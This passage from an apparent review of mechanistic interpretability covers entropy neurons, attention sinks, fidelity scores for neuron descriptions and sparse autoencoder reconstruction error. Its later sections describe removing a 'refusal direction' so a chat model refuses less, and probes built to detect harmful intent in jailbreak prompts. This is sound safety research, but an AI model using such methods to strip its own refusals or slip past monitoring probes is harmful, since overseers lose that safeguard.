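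We can't tell from the gains alone which directions matter. Xiao and Wilson made synthetic data from known features, in which the largest gain was 100 times the smallest, and scored how closely the autoencoders' directions matched those features. Removing the gains raised the score from 0.50 to 0.84 when the features existed before the scaling, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they existed only after the scaling.

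To test whether a model relies on sensitive low-variance directions, researchers can calculate $\sigma_j^2 v_j$ for each direction, then remove some directions with low variance but high gain. If the model relies on them, the loss should rise more than when researchers remove directions with high variance but low gain. In earlier layers, the sensitivity changes from input to input, so an average over ordinary text may not apply to a rare prompt.

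### Signals that the output barely reads

A signal along a direction with almost no gain can still affect the output indirectly. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding nearly ignores about a dozen directions. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons in the final layer that write almost entirely to these directions. Such a neuron hardly changes any logit directly, but it makes the residual-stream vector longer. The final LayerNorm then divides the vector by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together.

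Suppose two candidate words have logits of 4 and 1, which gives the first a probability of 95%. If the neuron doubles the divisor, the logits become 2 and 0.5, and the probability falls to 82%. The first word is still more likely, but the model is less confident. Researchers call neurons like this *entropy neurons*, because entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing a neuron's activation with its average and measuring the change in loss, then repeating the ablation with the LayerNorm divisor held at its original value. Calling the two changes $T$ and $D$, the share of the effect that depends on LayerNorm is

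$$1 - \frac{D}{T}$$

For 100 randomly chosen neurons, $D$ and $T$ were about the same. For six entropy neurons, $D$ was much smaller than $T$, and for some it was only a small fraction of $T$. Entropy neurons were found in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the same test would work on any transformer that normalises its final vector. Baroni and colleagues provide further support by showing that ablating the three strongest entropy neurons no longer had any effect in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. Some of that change may come from the fine-tuning itself, which also weakened these neurons in a copy that kept LayerNorm.

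One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 small seems to act as a hedge. It slightly increases the model's loss when the prediction is right but prevents a very large loss when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also gave the model repetitive text, where the next word is easy to predict. Limiting the neuron's activation to its average from before the repetition reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%.

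These neurons are weak only in their direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2 their output weights are unusually large, which is partly how researchers found them. But *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama-3-8B their output weights are relatively small, so a search for large weights could miss them.

Low-gain directions also help to control attention. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, examined the 5% of directions with the smallest gains in the unembedding of LLaMa2 models. A common way to interpret a residual-stream vector is to pass it through the unembedding and see which words score highest, but those directions barely affect the scores. Filtering them out early in the 13-billion-parameter model sharply increased its loss. When a filter removed signals in low-gain directions, the model continued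 a prompt about grizzly bears with a string of disconnected letters and numbers.

An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the text so far, even when none of it is useful. LLaMa2 learns to put the excess on the first token, which researchers call an *attention sink*. An early layer adds a large vector to that token, almost entirely in the low-gain directions. This vector attracts the excess attention, and because the unembedding gives almost no weight to these directions, what the heads read from the token barely changes the next prediction.

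To test this, Cancedda swapped the low-gain components of one text with those of another. The first token is identical in every text, so the swap left its components unchanged but scrambled those of the other tokens. The loss no longer rose sharply, but filtering only the first token brought the sharp rise back. This suggests that low-gain signals on most other tokens matter much less. Cancedda also found that keeping the lowest 5% of directions and filtering out the 25% with the next-smallest gains raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

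This is good evidence that a signal can matter a great deal while contributing almost nothing directly to the output. It is weaker evidence about faint signals, because the vector on the first token is very large, one of the extreme values that researchers call massive activations. The swap is still a useful test for any model, because it shows whether the model depends on that particular signal or only on having some signal along that direction.

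### Contributions that add up, and thresholds

A hundred units that each raise a logit by 0.05 raise it by 5 in total. If another unit raises it by 2, an explanation that keeps only that unit includes the largest single contribution but misses 5 of the total increase of 7. If the hundred contributions had random signs instead, their sum would typically be only about 0.5 in size. Small contributions matter much more when they have the same sign. Someone designing an adversarial input can look for changes that align them, and some researchers think superposition makes this easier.

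A signal can also grow from layer to layer. When Ameisen and colleagues analysed each layer separately on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they found a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. If every step multiplied the signal by 1.5, seven steps would multiply it by about 17. Their main method replaces such a chain with a single feature that writes to several later layers, which makes the graph easier to read but removes the growth from it.

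Researchers can detect contributions that add up by ablating the weak parts one at a time and then all together. If the separate effects are small but mostly in the same direction, and their sum is close to the combined effect, the contributions are adding up. If the combined effect is much larger than the sum, the parts are interacting, perhaps because each can compensate when another is missing. Ablating a random group of the same size would show whether the effect is specific to the weak parts.

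Thresholds are one reason effects don't simply add. The features in Ameisen and colleagues' work output nothing below a threshold and their full input above it. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 5 and receives inputs of 3, 1.9 and 0.2. The inputs total 5.1, so the feature outputs 5.1. The smallest input supplies just 4% of this, so a rule that kept only enough of the largest inputs to make up 80% of the total would drop it. But without that input, the total would be 4.9 and the feature would output zero.

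A typical neuron changes more gradually. In this example, a neuron that outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 5 would go from 0.1 to zero, and the change would matter only if later weights magnified it. The sharpest threshold is often the choice of the next word. If the top two words have logits of 7.00 and 6.98 and the model always picks the highest, raising the second by 0.03 makes the model pick that word instead, and the rest of the text continues from there.

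Tighidet and colleagues tested the effect of entropy neurons on such choices. They gave the small language model Phi-1.5 prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", always took the most likely continuation, and replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with their averages. Where the model had originally given neither the false answer in the prompt nor the answer it had learned in training, 2.5% of its answers switched to the false one, compared with an average of 0.3% for random groups of neurons. Where it had originally given the learned answer, the figures were 0.4% and 0.2%. Shrinking every logit by the same factor can't change which is highest, so these switches presumably came from the neurons' small remaining effects on individual logits when two answers were nearly tied.

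Researchers can tell a threshold from a gradual effect by changing an activation in small steps and plotting the output. A threshold appears as a flat stretch followed by a jump or a change of slope. The test has to include inputs close to the threshold, because the same change may do nothing on a typical input.

### Absence as a cause

An activation of zero can also be part of the reason for an output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, until features that represent familiar people or topics suppress them. This suppression allows the model to answer "basketball" when someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. When the question is about an invented person, Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model replies that it doesn't know. Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the features for familiar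 people and topics on the Batkin question, and the model named a sport, apparently at random.

Weak activations seem to be enough to make a model give a wrong answer instead of declining. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several known-entity features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan, and they helped to suppress the "can't answer" features. Inhibiting the known-entity features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Interesting effects generally required changes much larger than the features' natural activations, so these features are probably only part of the explanation.

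Ferrando (2024), a separate study using sparse autoencoders, supports the general idea. Some directions in a model's activations indicate whether it recognises a person or thing. Steering the model along these directions can make it refuse questions about things it recognises, or invent facts about things it doesn't.

A graph of active features leaves out this suppression. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the same problem can occur across many prompts if we discard connections between features that are never active together. If one feature always suppresses another, their connection keeps them from being active together, so it would be discarded.

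Ameisen and colleagues look for suppressed features by comparing pairs of similar prompts, such as the questions about Jordan and Batkin, and focusing on features that are active on at least one prompt in each pair. This works well when a researcher already has some idea of what the missing feature might be. They also suggest ablating active features and looking for inactive ones that switch on. This requires less guessing, but the researcher has to search tens of millions of inactive features. Ablating active features one at a time also misses any feature that two of them can each suppress alone.

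## Do fidelity scores show what was dropped?

Researchers can't manually check every weak activation, threshold and suppressed feature that an explanation might omit, so they usually rely on a score. For a description of a unit, the score measures how well the description predicts the unit's activations. For a sparse autoencoder, it measures how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals, or how well the model performs when it runs on the reconstructions. An explanation can score high on any of these measures and still leave out a great deal.

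### Scores for descriptions

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, the team ran 50,000 texts through the model and generated each neuron's description from the 20 texts that activated it most. They tested the descriptions by *simulation scoring*, in which GPT-4 reads a description and a text and predicts the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

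The result depends heavily on the choice of texts. Random texts alone work badly because most neurons are rarely active. If a neuron is active in 1 text in 1,000, ten random texts have a 99% chance of containing no activation, which leaves nothing to correlate. Bills and colleagues therefore based each score on five texts with the neuron's top activations and five random ones, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. OpenAI reports, in a summary with the same title as the paper, that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. It takes this to mean that their descriptions account for most of their "top-activating behavior", a claim that covers only their strongest activations.

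Here is an imaginary unit in an image classifier, tested on 100,000 photographs. Its activation is 10 on 100 of them, 1 on another 900, and zero on the rest. The description "snow" fits all 100 of the strong activations, 90 of the weak ones, and 10 photographs on which the unit is inactive. Two standard measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit the description and activate the unit}}{\text{inputs that fit the description}} = \frac{190}{200} = 95\%$$

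$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{inputs that fit the description and activate the unit}}{\text{inputs that activate the unit}} = \frac{190}{1000} = 19\%$$

The unit is active in nearly every photograph with snow, but four out of five of its activations occur without snow. Someone who checks only the 100 strong activations will find snow in all of them and report a recall of 100%. Adding five random photographs hardly helps, because there is a 96% chance that none of them weakly activates the unit.

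A description can also be too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) discusses a neuron that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "stop" gets a high simulation score, although it would wrongly predict activation on "bus stop". Five random texts are unlikely to contain such a counterexample.

Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They tested precision on sentences with words that fit the description, and recall on sentences with words that activate the neuron. Any activation above zero counted, so missing a weak one lowered recall as much as missing a strong one. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A neuron described as "days of the week" was active for a Wednesday but not for a Thursday, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.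 Among these 300 descriptions, those with higher simulation scores weren't more accurate, though the scores covered too narrow a range for this to mean much.

### Which scores notice a bad description?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 scores using two sanity checks. In the first, they took a correct list of the inputs that fit a concept and removed a random half, which makes the concept too narrow. In the second, they doubled the correct list by adding random inputs, which makes the concept too broad. To pass, a score had to fall after each change for more than 90% of the units in every test.

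Most scores failed. Adding wrong inputs never lowered recall, and removing right ones lowered precision for only 46% of real units. Correlation over a uniform sample fell for more than 99% of real units in both checks. But when half the sample came from the unit's highest activations, as in simulation scoring, correlation fell for only 60% of units in the second check. This is because, as in the "stop" example, a small random sample includes few of the wrong inputs for a rare concept.

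Besides correlation, the scores that passed included *F1*, which combines precision and recall, and *intersection over union* (IoU), which divides the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the unit by the number that do either. Oikarinen and colleagues present passing as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, and the snow example shows why. The correlation between "snow" and the unit's activation is 0.74, even though the description misses 81% of the activating photographs. A yes-or-no description that fitted all 1,000 of them and no others would have a correlation of only 0.57, because it would treat an activation of 1 like an activation of 10. So correlation can favour a description of the top even on a perfect sample. (A description that also predicted the size of each activation would do better than both.)

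The IoU for "snow" is only 0.19 if any activation above zero counts as active, but 0.5 if only strong activations count. Researchers who choose a high threshold assume that weak activations don't matter, and they can't use the score to check that assumption because it excludes those activations.

Human raters can now judge descriptions over a unit's whole activation range, and the descriptions score poorly. Labelling all 50,000 images in a test set for one neuron and one description costs about $600. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) reduced this to about $2 by using a cheap model to guess which images would be most informative, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They tested five methods on 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. The best method, which describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, reached an average correlation of only about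 0.2. It was also the only one designed to cover all activation levels. Two methods that have a language model describe the top images did no better than simpler ones, partly because their descriptions were too specific. Two of the researchers had invented the winning method, but favouritism is unlikely to explain low scores for every method. One possible explanation is that some neurons have no short description.

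None of these scores measures how a unit affects the output. Huang and colleagues tested such effects by swapping activations between prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a neuron carries the year, then copying its activation from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001 instead of 2024. On tasks like this one, they ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions matched the concept, then swapped increasing numbers of them. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose measured activations followed the concept had a much larger effect, so the tasks did depend on neurons that the descriptions failed to pick out. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

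A causal test like this guards against a description that is accurate but irrelevant. But it can't reveal a second function, because a neuron that helps with both years and chemical formulas would pass a test about years.

### Scores for reconstructions

The usual score for a sparse autoencoder is the *fraction of variance unexplained*, or FVU. With $x$ for an activation vector, $\hat{x}$ for its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ for the average activation,

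$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 1 means it is no better than always predicting the average. An FVU of 0.04 is the same as "96% of variance explained".

FVU treats errors of equal length as equally bad, whatever later layers do with them. It can also favour an autoencoder with the wrong features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from 50 known features, with about 11 active at a time, and compared two autoencoders that could use only about five at a time. The one built from the true features had a squared error of 4.88. The other, trained in the ordinary way, had an error of 2.73 because it had learned to blend features that tend to occur together. Its FVU would therefore have been lower, even though its features did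 not match the true ones.

*Loss recovered* measures the effect on the model's predictions. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the reconstructions and let the rest of the model run. They compare the resulting loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$, with the normal loss, $L$, and with the loss when they set the activations to zero, $L_0$:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L}$$

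The percentage of loss recovered is easy to misread because its baseline is the model with a whole layer of the residual stream zeroed, which wrecks the model. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with the reconstructions in place, GPT-4's loss was about what they expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

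Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.00, zeroing a layer raises it to 12.00, and replacing the layer's output with an autoencoder's reconstruction raises it to only 2.18. The autoencoder has recovered 9.82 of the 10 points, or 98.2%, but this score is measured against a model broken by zeroing the layer. Comparing the result with a working but weaker model makes the loss look larger, because language models improve slowly as training compute grows. If it takes ten times the compute to lower the loss from 2.18 to 2.00, the model with the autoencoder performs only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

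A model trained with a tenth of the compute can be much less capable, so the second comparison is more useful. But it still uses average loss, so it doesn't show which abilities get worse, or whether the damage is spread over all tokens or concentrated on a few.

### When one direction dominates the score

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that massive activations, the extreme values behind attention sinks, distort both FVU and the ranking of features by importance. In the middle layers of the ten language models studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan call the variance in all other directions the *content* variance.

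Any reconstruction error splits into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The same holds for the variance, so if $V$ is the total variance and $w_1$ is PC1's share, the two parts are $w_1V$ and $(1-w_1)V$. Writing $E_{\text{PC1}}$ and $E_{\text{content}}$ for the average squared errors,

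$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{E_{\text{PC1}} + E_{\text{content}}}{V} = w_1\,\frac{E_{\text{PC1}}}{w_1V} + (1-w_1)\,\frac{E_{\text{content}}}{(1-w_1)V}$$

The two fractions on the right are the FVUs of the two parts, so

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

The autoencoders rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, which makes the first term negligible. The reported FVU is then just the content FVU multiplied by $1-w_1$.

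In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 99.888%, and the autoencoder leaves 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. Multiplying 0.330 by 0.00112 gives 0.00037, so the autoencoder appears to explain 99.96% of the variance. The reported FVU understates the content error by a factor of about 890. Delisle and Tan measured these values on ordinary Wikipedia text:

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Reported unexplained | Content unexplained | Understated by |
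|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 890 times |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 times |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 22 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 4.5 times |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 3.3 times |

The Qwen autoencoder is less accurate than the one for Gemma-2-9B outside the first principal component (PC1), even though it is 180 times as accurate by the reported score.

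The same direction also disturbs the ranking of features. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on each model, changing only the random seed, and ranked each feature by how much the loss rose when they set it to zero. They counted a feature as reproducible if another autoencoder had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction. In GPT-2, Qwen and three of the Pythia models, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features had no match on average, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

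This happens because there are endless ways to build one direction out of several others. Suppose an autoencoder has to produce a value of 100 along PC1. It can use one feature that points exactly that way, or two that point 60 degrees to either side of it, each with an activation of 100. Each of the two contributes 50 along PC1 and about 87 sideways, and the sideways parts cancel. If a researcher removes one of the two, nothing cancels the other's sideways part, which then disrupts the later layers. The removed feature looks very important, but much of the damage comes from breaking a cancellation that exists only in this autoencoder. In four models, removing just the sideways parts of the top 50 features did 88–100% as much damage as removing the entire features.

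An explanation that keeps the 50 most important features can therefore keep artefacts and discard features that the model uses. Delisle and Tan tested this by trying to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" with five features from the top 50. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they excluded features that point even slightly along PC1 and ranked the rest, it worked on 9%, 32% and 4% of sentences, respectively. These rates are modest, but the autoencoder already contained the useful features, ranked below the original top 50.

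Excluding features in this way needs no retraining. The fuller correction is to subtract the PC1 part of each activation, train the autoencoder on what is left, and add the PC1 part back to its output. In the affected models, this raised the reproducible share of the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen, it also cut the content error by a third and the damage to the model's predictions by 44%, though the corrected autoencoder still left 22% of the content variance unexplained. In the other models, the content error fell by less than 5%.

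### How far the problem extends

The two Gemma models needed little correction. 87% and 92% of their top 50 features were already reproducible, and in Gemma-2-2B the switch between "is" and "are" worked on about 64% of sentences with or without the correction. Layers within a model also differ. PC1 explains about 94% of the variance in the middle of Pythia-1.4B but only 11% in its final layer, where the problem disappears.

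The distortion is also small for many of the autoencoders that other researchers use. Delisle and Tan found that the content FVU was typically only 2–5% higher than the total FVU for the published Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 collections. Rescaling each activation before training helps explain this. For the Qwen Scope collection, the typical ratio of content FVU to total FVU was 99, but it fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of tokens with the most extreme activations, as the collection's makers had done in training.

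How researchers measure importance also partly explains why top features reproduce poorly. When Delisle and Tan replaced a GPT-2 feature's activation with another of its non-zero values instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 features were reproducible without correction. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change raised the figure to only 27.5%.

Not all the unexplained variance matters to behaviour. Qwen's loss rose by only 0.12, from 2.51 to 2.63, with a third of the content variance missing. Pythia-6.9B was missing somewhat less, but its loss rose by twice as much. A content FVU of 33% therefore shows that a lot is missing, but doesn't show whether the missing part is noise or something the model needs. "Content" is also a slightly misleading name, because PC1 carries the massive activations, which the model needs.

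### What an average says about rare inputs

Correcting for PC1 makes FVU reflect the other directions better, but FVU is still an average over ordinary text, as are loss recovered and most circuit scores. These averages can hide rare effects, as the average effect did for the component with two functions.

Suppose that replacing activations with reconstructions raises the loss by 5 on only 1 token in 10,000. This makes the correct token about 150 times less probable there, but adds just 0.0005 to the average loss, while the Qwen autoencoder adds 0.12. In the earlier example, where zeroing the layer raised the loss by 10, the same error would lower the loss recovered by 0.005 percentage points. No one would notice either change. The Qwen figure could come from a small rise on every token, or from a rise of 5 on 2.3% of tokens and none on the others.

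The Qwen autoencoder's errors are uneven across tokens. On the 1.9% of tokens with the largest activations, it used about 63 of its 64 active features for directions partly aligned with PC1, leaving almost none for the rest of the vector. The squared error outside PC1 was 18 times as large on those tokens as on ordinary ones, so they account for about a quarter of all the error outside PC1. These tokens are easy to find because their activations are so large, but other rare inputs may not stand out this way.

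An average puts some limit on rare failures because it limits how often they happen multiplied by how bad they are. Even very rare failures can show up in the average if they are bad enough, like the three samples that dominated the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm. But the limit weakens as failures become rarer or milder, and it doesn't apply to inputs missing from the test data. OpenAI similarly warns that its neuron descriptions capture only a correlation, not the mechanism behind it, so even a high-scoring description may do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

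Researchers can score unusual inputs separately, for example by measuring loss recovered only on prompts in scrambled spelling. The score then doesn't depend on how rare such prompts are in ordinary text, but someone has to think of testing them. Researchers can also sort a large test set by how much the model's performance drops on each input and read the worst cases, which takes less foresight. This finds only failures on inputs in the set, and an attacker can choose others.

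## What is in the part that sparse autoencoders fail to rebuild?

Scores such as FVU measure the average size of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, but not what the error contains. Researchers can compute the whole vector $e$ for any token, so they can study its contents directly.

Suppose the error points one way when a prompt is in French and another way when it is in English, so it contains information about the language. The model may not use this information, in which case deleting the error won't change the output. Even if the model does use it, some features may also indicate the language, so an explanation built from features would still include the language. An explanation misses something important only when the model uses information in the error that the features lack, and most experiments test only part of this condition.

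### How much of the error is predictable

If the error were mostly random noise, no simple formula would predict it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried two formulas on published autoencoders for the language models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B:

$$\lVert e\rVert^2 \approx a\cdot x \qquad\qquad e \approx Bx$$

The formula on the left predicts the error's squared length from a sum of the numbers in $x$, weighted by $a$. The one on the right uses a matrix $B$ to predict the whole error vector. Engels and colleagues fitted $a$ and $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested them on 97,000 others. Depending on the model, layer and autoencoder, the first formula explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length, and the second explained 15–72% of the variance in the error vector.

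Missing features would leave errors that can be predicted linearly from the autoencoder's input $x$. Suppose an autoencoder lacks two features with perpendicular directions, one with an activation of 0 or 3 and the other with an activation of 0 or 4, and rebuilds everything else perfectly. The error is then the part of $x$ that lies along those two directions, which is a linear function of $x$ as long as no other feature overlaps with them. Its squared length is 0, 9, 16 or 25, which is always 3 times the first activation plus 4 times the second, so it is linear in the activations too.

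Engels and colleagues call $Bx$ the *linear error* and the rest, $e - Bx$, the *nonlinear error*. Setting weak activations to zero can produce nonlinear error. Suppose the autoencoder has a feature but zeroes any activation below 3. True activations of 1, 2, 4 and 9 then leave errors of 1, 2, 0 and 0, which no straight line fits.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, larger autoencoders had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error when the number of active features per token was held fixed. This suggests that the added features capture part of what had been linear error. If so, making autoencoders larger will not remove the nonlinear error. Some linear error also remained when Engels and colleagues extended their curves to much larger sizes.

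They also trained new autoencoders on the two kinds of error. The one trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for nonlinear error, and a language model could describe its features slightly better. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error. But the gap is small, and sparse features still explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so it can't all be unstructured noise.

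Another possible cause of nonlinear error is that the autoencoder picks the wrong features for a token. Engels and colleagues replaced its quick choice with a slower search over the same features. The search cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. However, it was limited to the same number of features per token, so it still had to leave out the weaker ones. Autoencoders that could use more features per token had less nonlinear error, as we would expect if weak activations make up part of it, though this doesn't prove that they do.

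Small and large autoencoders tend to have high error on the same inputs. A small autoencoder's squared error on each token, multiplied by a constant, predicted a larger one's well. But *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that 131,000-feature autoencoders for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features. A concept that one training run leaves in the error may therefore have its own feature in another, even if both runs have high error on the same passages.

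### Whether the model uses the error

Engels and colleagues also tested how each kind of error affects the model's predictions. They ran Gemma 2 9B on the reconstructions, then added back only the linear error or only the nonlinear error. Each recovered about as much of the lost performance as expected from its size. If the model ignored the nonlinear error, adding it back would have recovered nothing. The loss is averaged over tokens, so the benefit could have come from many of them or only a few.

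At first, the reconstruction errors seemed unusually harmful for their size. Gurnee (2024) found that replacing activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions changed the model's next-word probabilities far more than moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that autoencoders were systematically losing something the model depended on.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argued that the comparison was unfair. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and changes along the directions with more variation tend to affect the output more. Much of a completely random change lies in directions where real activations hardly vary. Less of an autoencoder's error lies in those directions, because the error comes from a real activation.

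Their fairer comparison takes two activations $x_1$ and $x_2$ from unrelated tokens and moves the original activation along the difference between them. If activations are sums of features, this difference is a mixture of features:

$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \left[f_i(x_1) - f_i(x_2)\right] d_i$$

An earlier attempt at a better comparison moved each activation towards another one. This partly removes whatever the original activation represents, and that removal has an unusually large effect. Using two unrelated activations avoids this problem.

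With the new comparison, most of the gap disappeared. In layer 6, the reconstructions and the mixtures of features changed the predictions by nearly the same amount. The match was less consistent in other layers. Engels and colleagues later said the effect had disappeared, but Lee and Heimersheim said the differences between layers still needed explaining.

The errors therefore no longer look unusually harmful, but they don't look harmless either, because on average an error in layer 6 changes the output about as much as an equally long mixture of real features. However, when Lee and Heimersheim gradually lengthened a change to the activations, the output typically stayed almost the same at first and then began to shift more steadily. This initial plateau gives some support to the view that the model tolerates small errors.

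The plateaus also suggest that some of what explanations miss lies outside the error. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations that researchers made by adding autoencoder features together. Even when the researchers copied some of the statistics and geometry of real feature activations, the results lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. GPT-2 apparently responds to something about how features occur together that a list of active features leaves out.

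The reconstruction error can affect a model's behaviour as well as its average loss. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that behaviour suppressed through autoencoder features could return, mainly through this error.

### Refusals and the choice of training text

Chat models refuse many harmful requests. Researchers can find a direction in a model's activations that is closely connected to refusal by taking the average activation at the end of harmful instructions and subtracting the average at the end of harmless ones. Removing this *refusal direction* from the activations makes the model refuse much less often, so the model does use it.

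Since every activation is a reconstruction plus an error, the refusal direction $r$ also has two parts:

$$r = \left(\bar{\hat{x}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\hat{x}}_{\text{harmless}}\right) + \left(\bar{e}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{e}_{\text{harmless}}\right)$$

The bars denote averages. If the errors were unrelated to harm, the last two averages would be equal and the reconstructions alone would give the whole refusal direction. Any part of the direction missing from the reconstructions is information about harm that the autoencoder has left in the error.

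Kissane and colleagues measured this shortfall in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024). They trained two autoencoders on the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using the Pile, a large general collection of text, and the other using conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. On chat text, the chat-trained autoencoder did only moderately better by standard measures. It recovered 96.2% of the loss, compared with 95.1% for the Pile autoencoder, and explained 81% of the variance, compared with 75%.

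The difference was much larger for the refusal direction, where the chat autoencoder's reconstructions gave a direction significantly closer to the true one than the Pile autoencoder's did. A single feature from the chat autoencoder approximated the refusal direction so well that it took more than 32 features from the Pile autoencoder to do better. That feature responded mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The most similar feature in the Pile autoencoder seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, such as the word "bomb".

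Kissane and colleagues tested whether the chat feature affected the model's behavior by removing its direction from the activations and giving the model 100 harmful instructions. This reduced refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction did, while removing the best Pile feature was less effective. Someone studying the model with only the Pile autoencoder would have found features related to harm but could easily have missed the more specific one that controls refusals.

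The text used to train the autoencoder mattered even more than which version of the model it learned from. An autoencoder trained with conversations on the base model, before its chat training, rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained with the Pile on the chat model. The study covers only one small model, with a single autoencoder for each combination of model version and text. It also didn't measure how much the part of the refusal direction left in the error contributes to refusals, which it could have done by removing only that part.

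### Detecting harmful intent on unfamiliar prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoder features help detect harmful requests. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. A plain linear probe computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, while a sparse feature probe uses only a few of the autoencoder's features.

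The task was to recognise harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, even when the prompt included a *jailbreak*, text meant to get past the model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts also contained harmful-looking text but, for example, asked only how many words it had. The researchers trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. The test prompts used new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

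The plain probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Those that used about 20 features fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse than the plain probes on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A probe limited to 20 features could do badly because it ignores all the others. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the full reconstruction $\hat{x}$, which includes the contribution of every active feature. These probes were also significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes on the original activations. The two inputs differ only by the reconstruction error, so the autoencoders had probably discarded something that helps identify harmful intent.

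It is less clear whether the model uses this information. A probe can find a pattern that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, so a good probe might be combining many smaller clues. This may not matter much for monitoring, because a useful warning sign doesn't have to be a cause, but it matters more for explaining why the model refused.

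The result was one of several that led the team to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Another came from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), whose *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared feature probes with simpler methods. Their *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that feature probes did not consistently do better under difficult conditions. This is weaker evidence about the error, because a feature probe that only matches a plain one may not have lost anything.

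### When the error takes over the diagram

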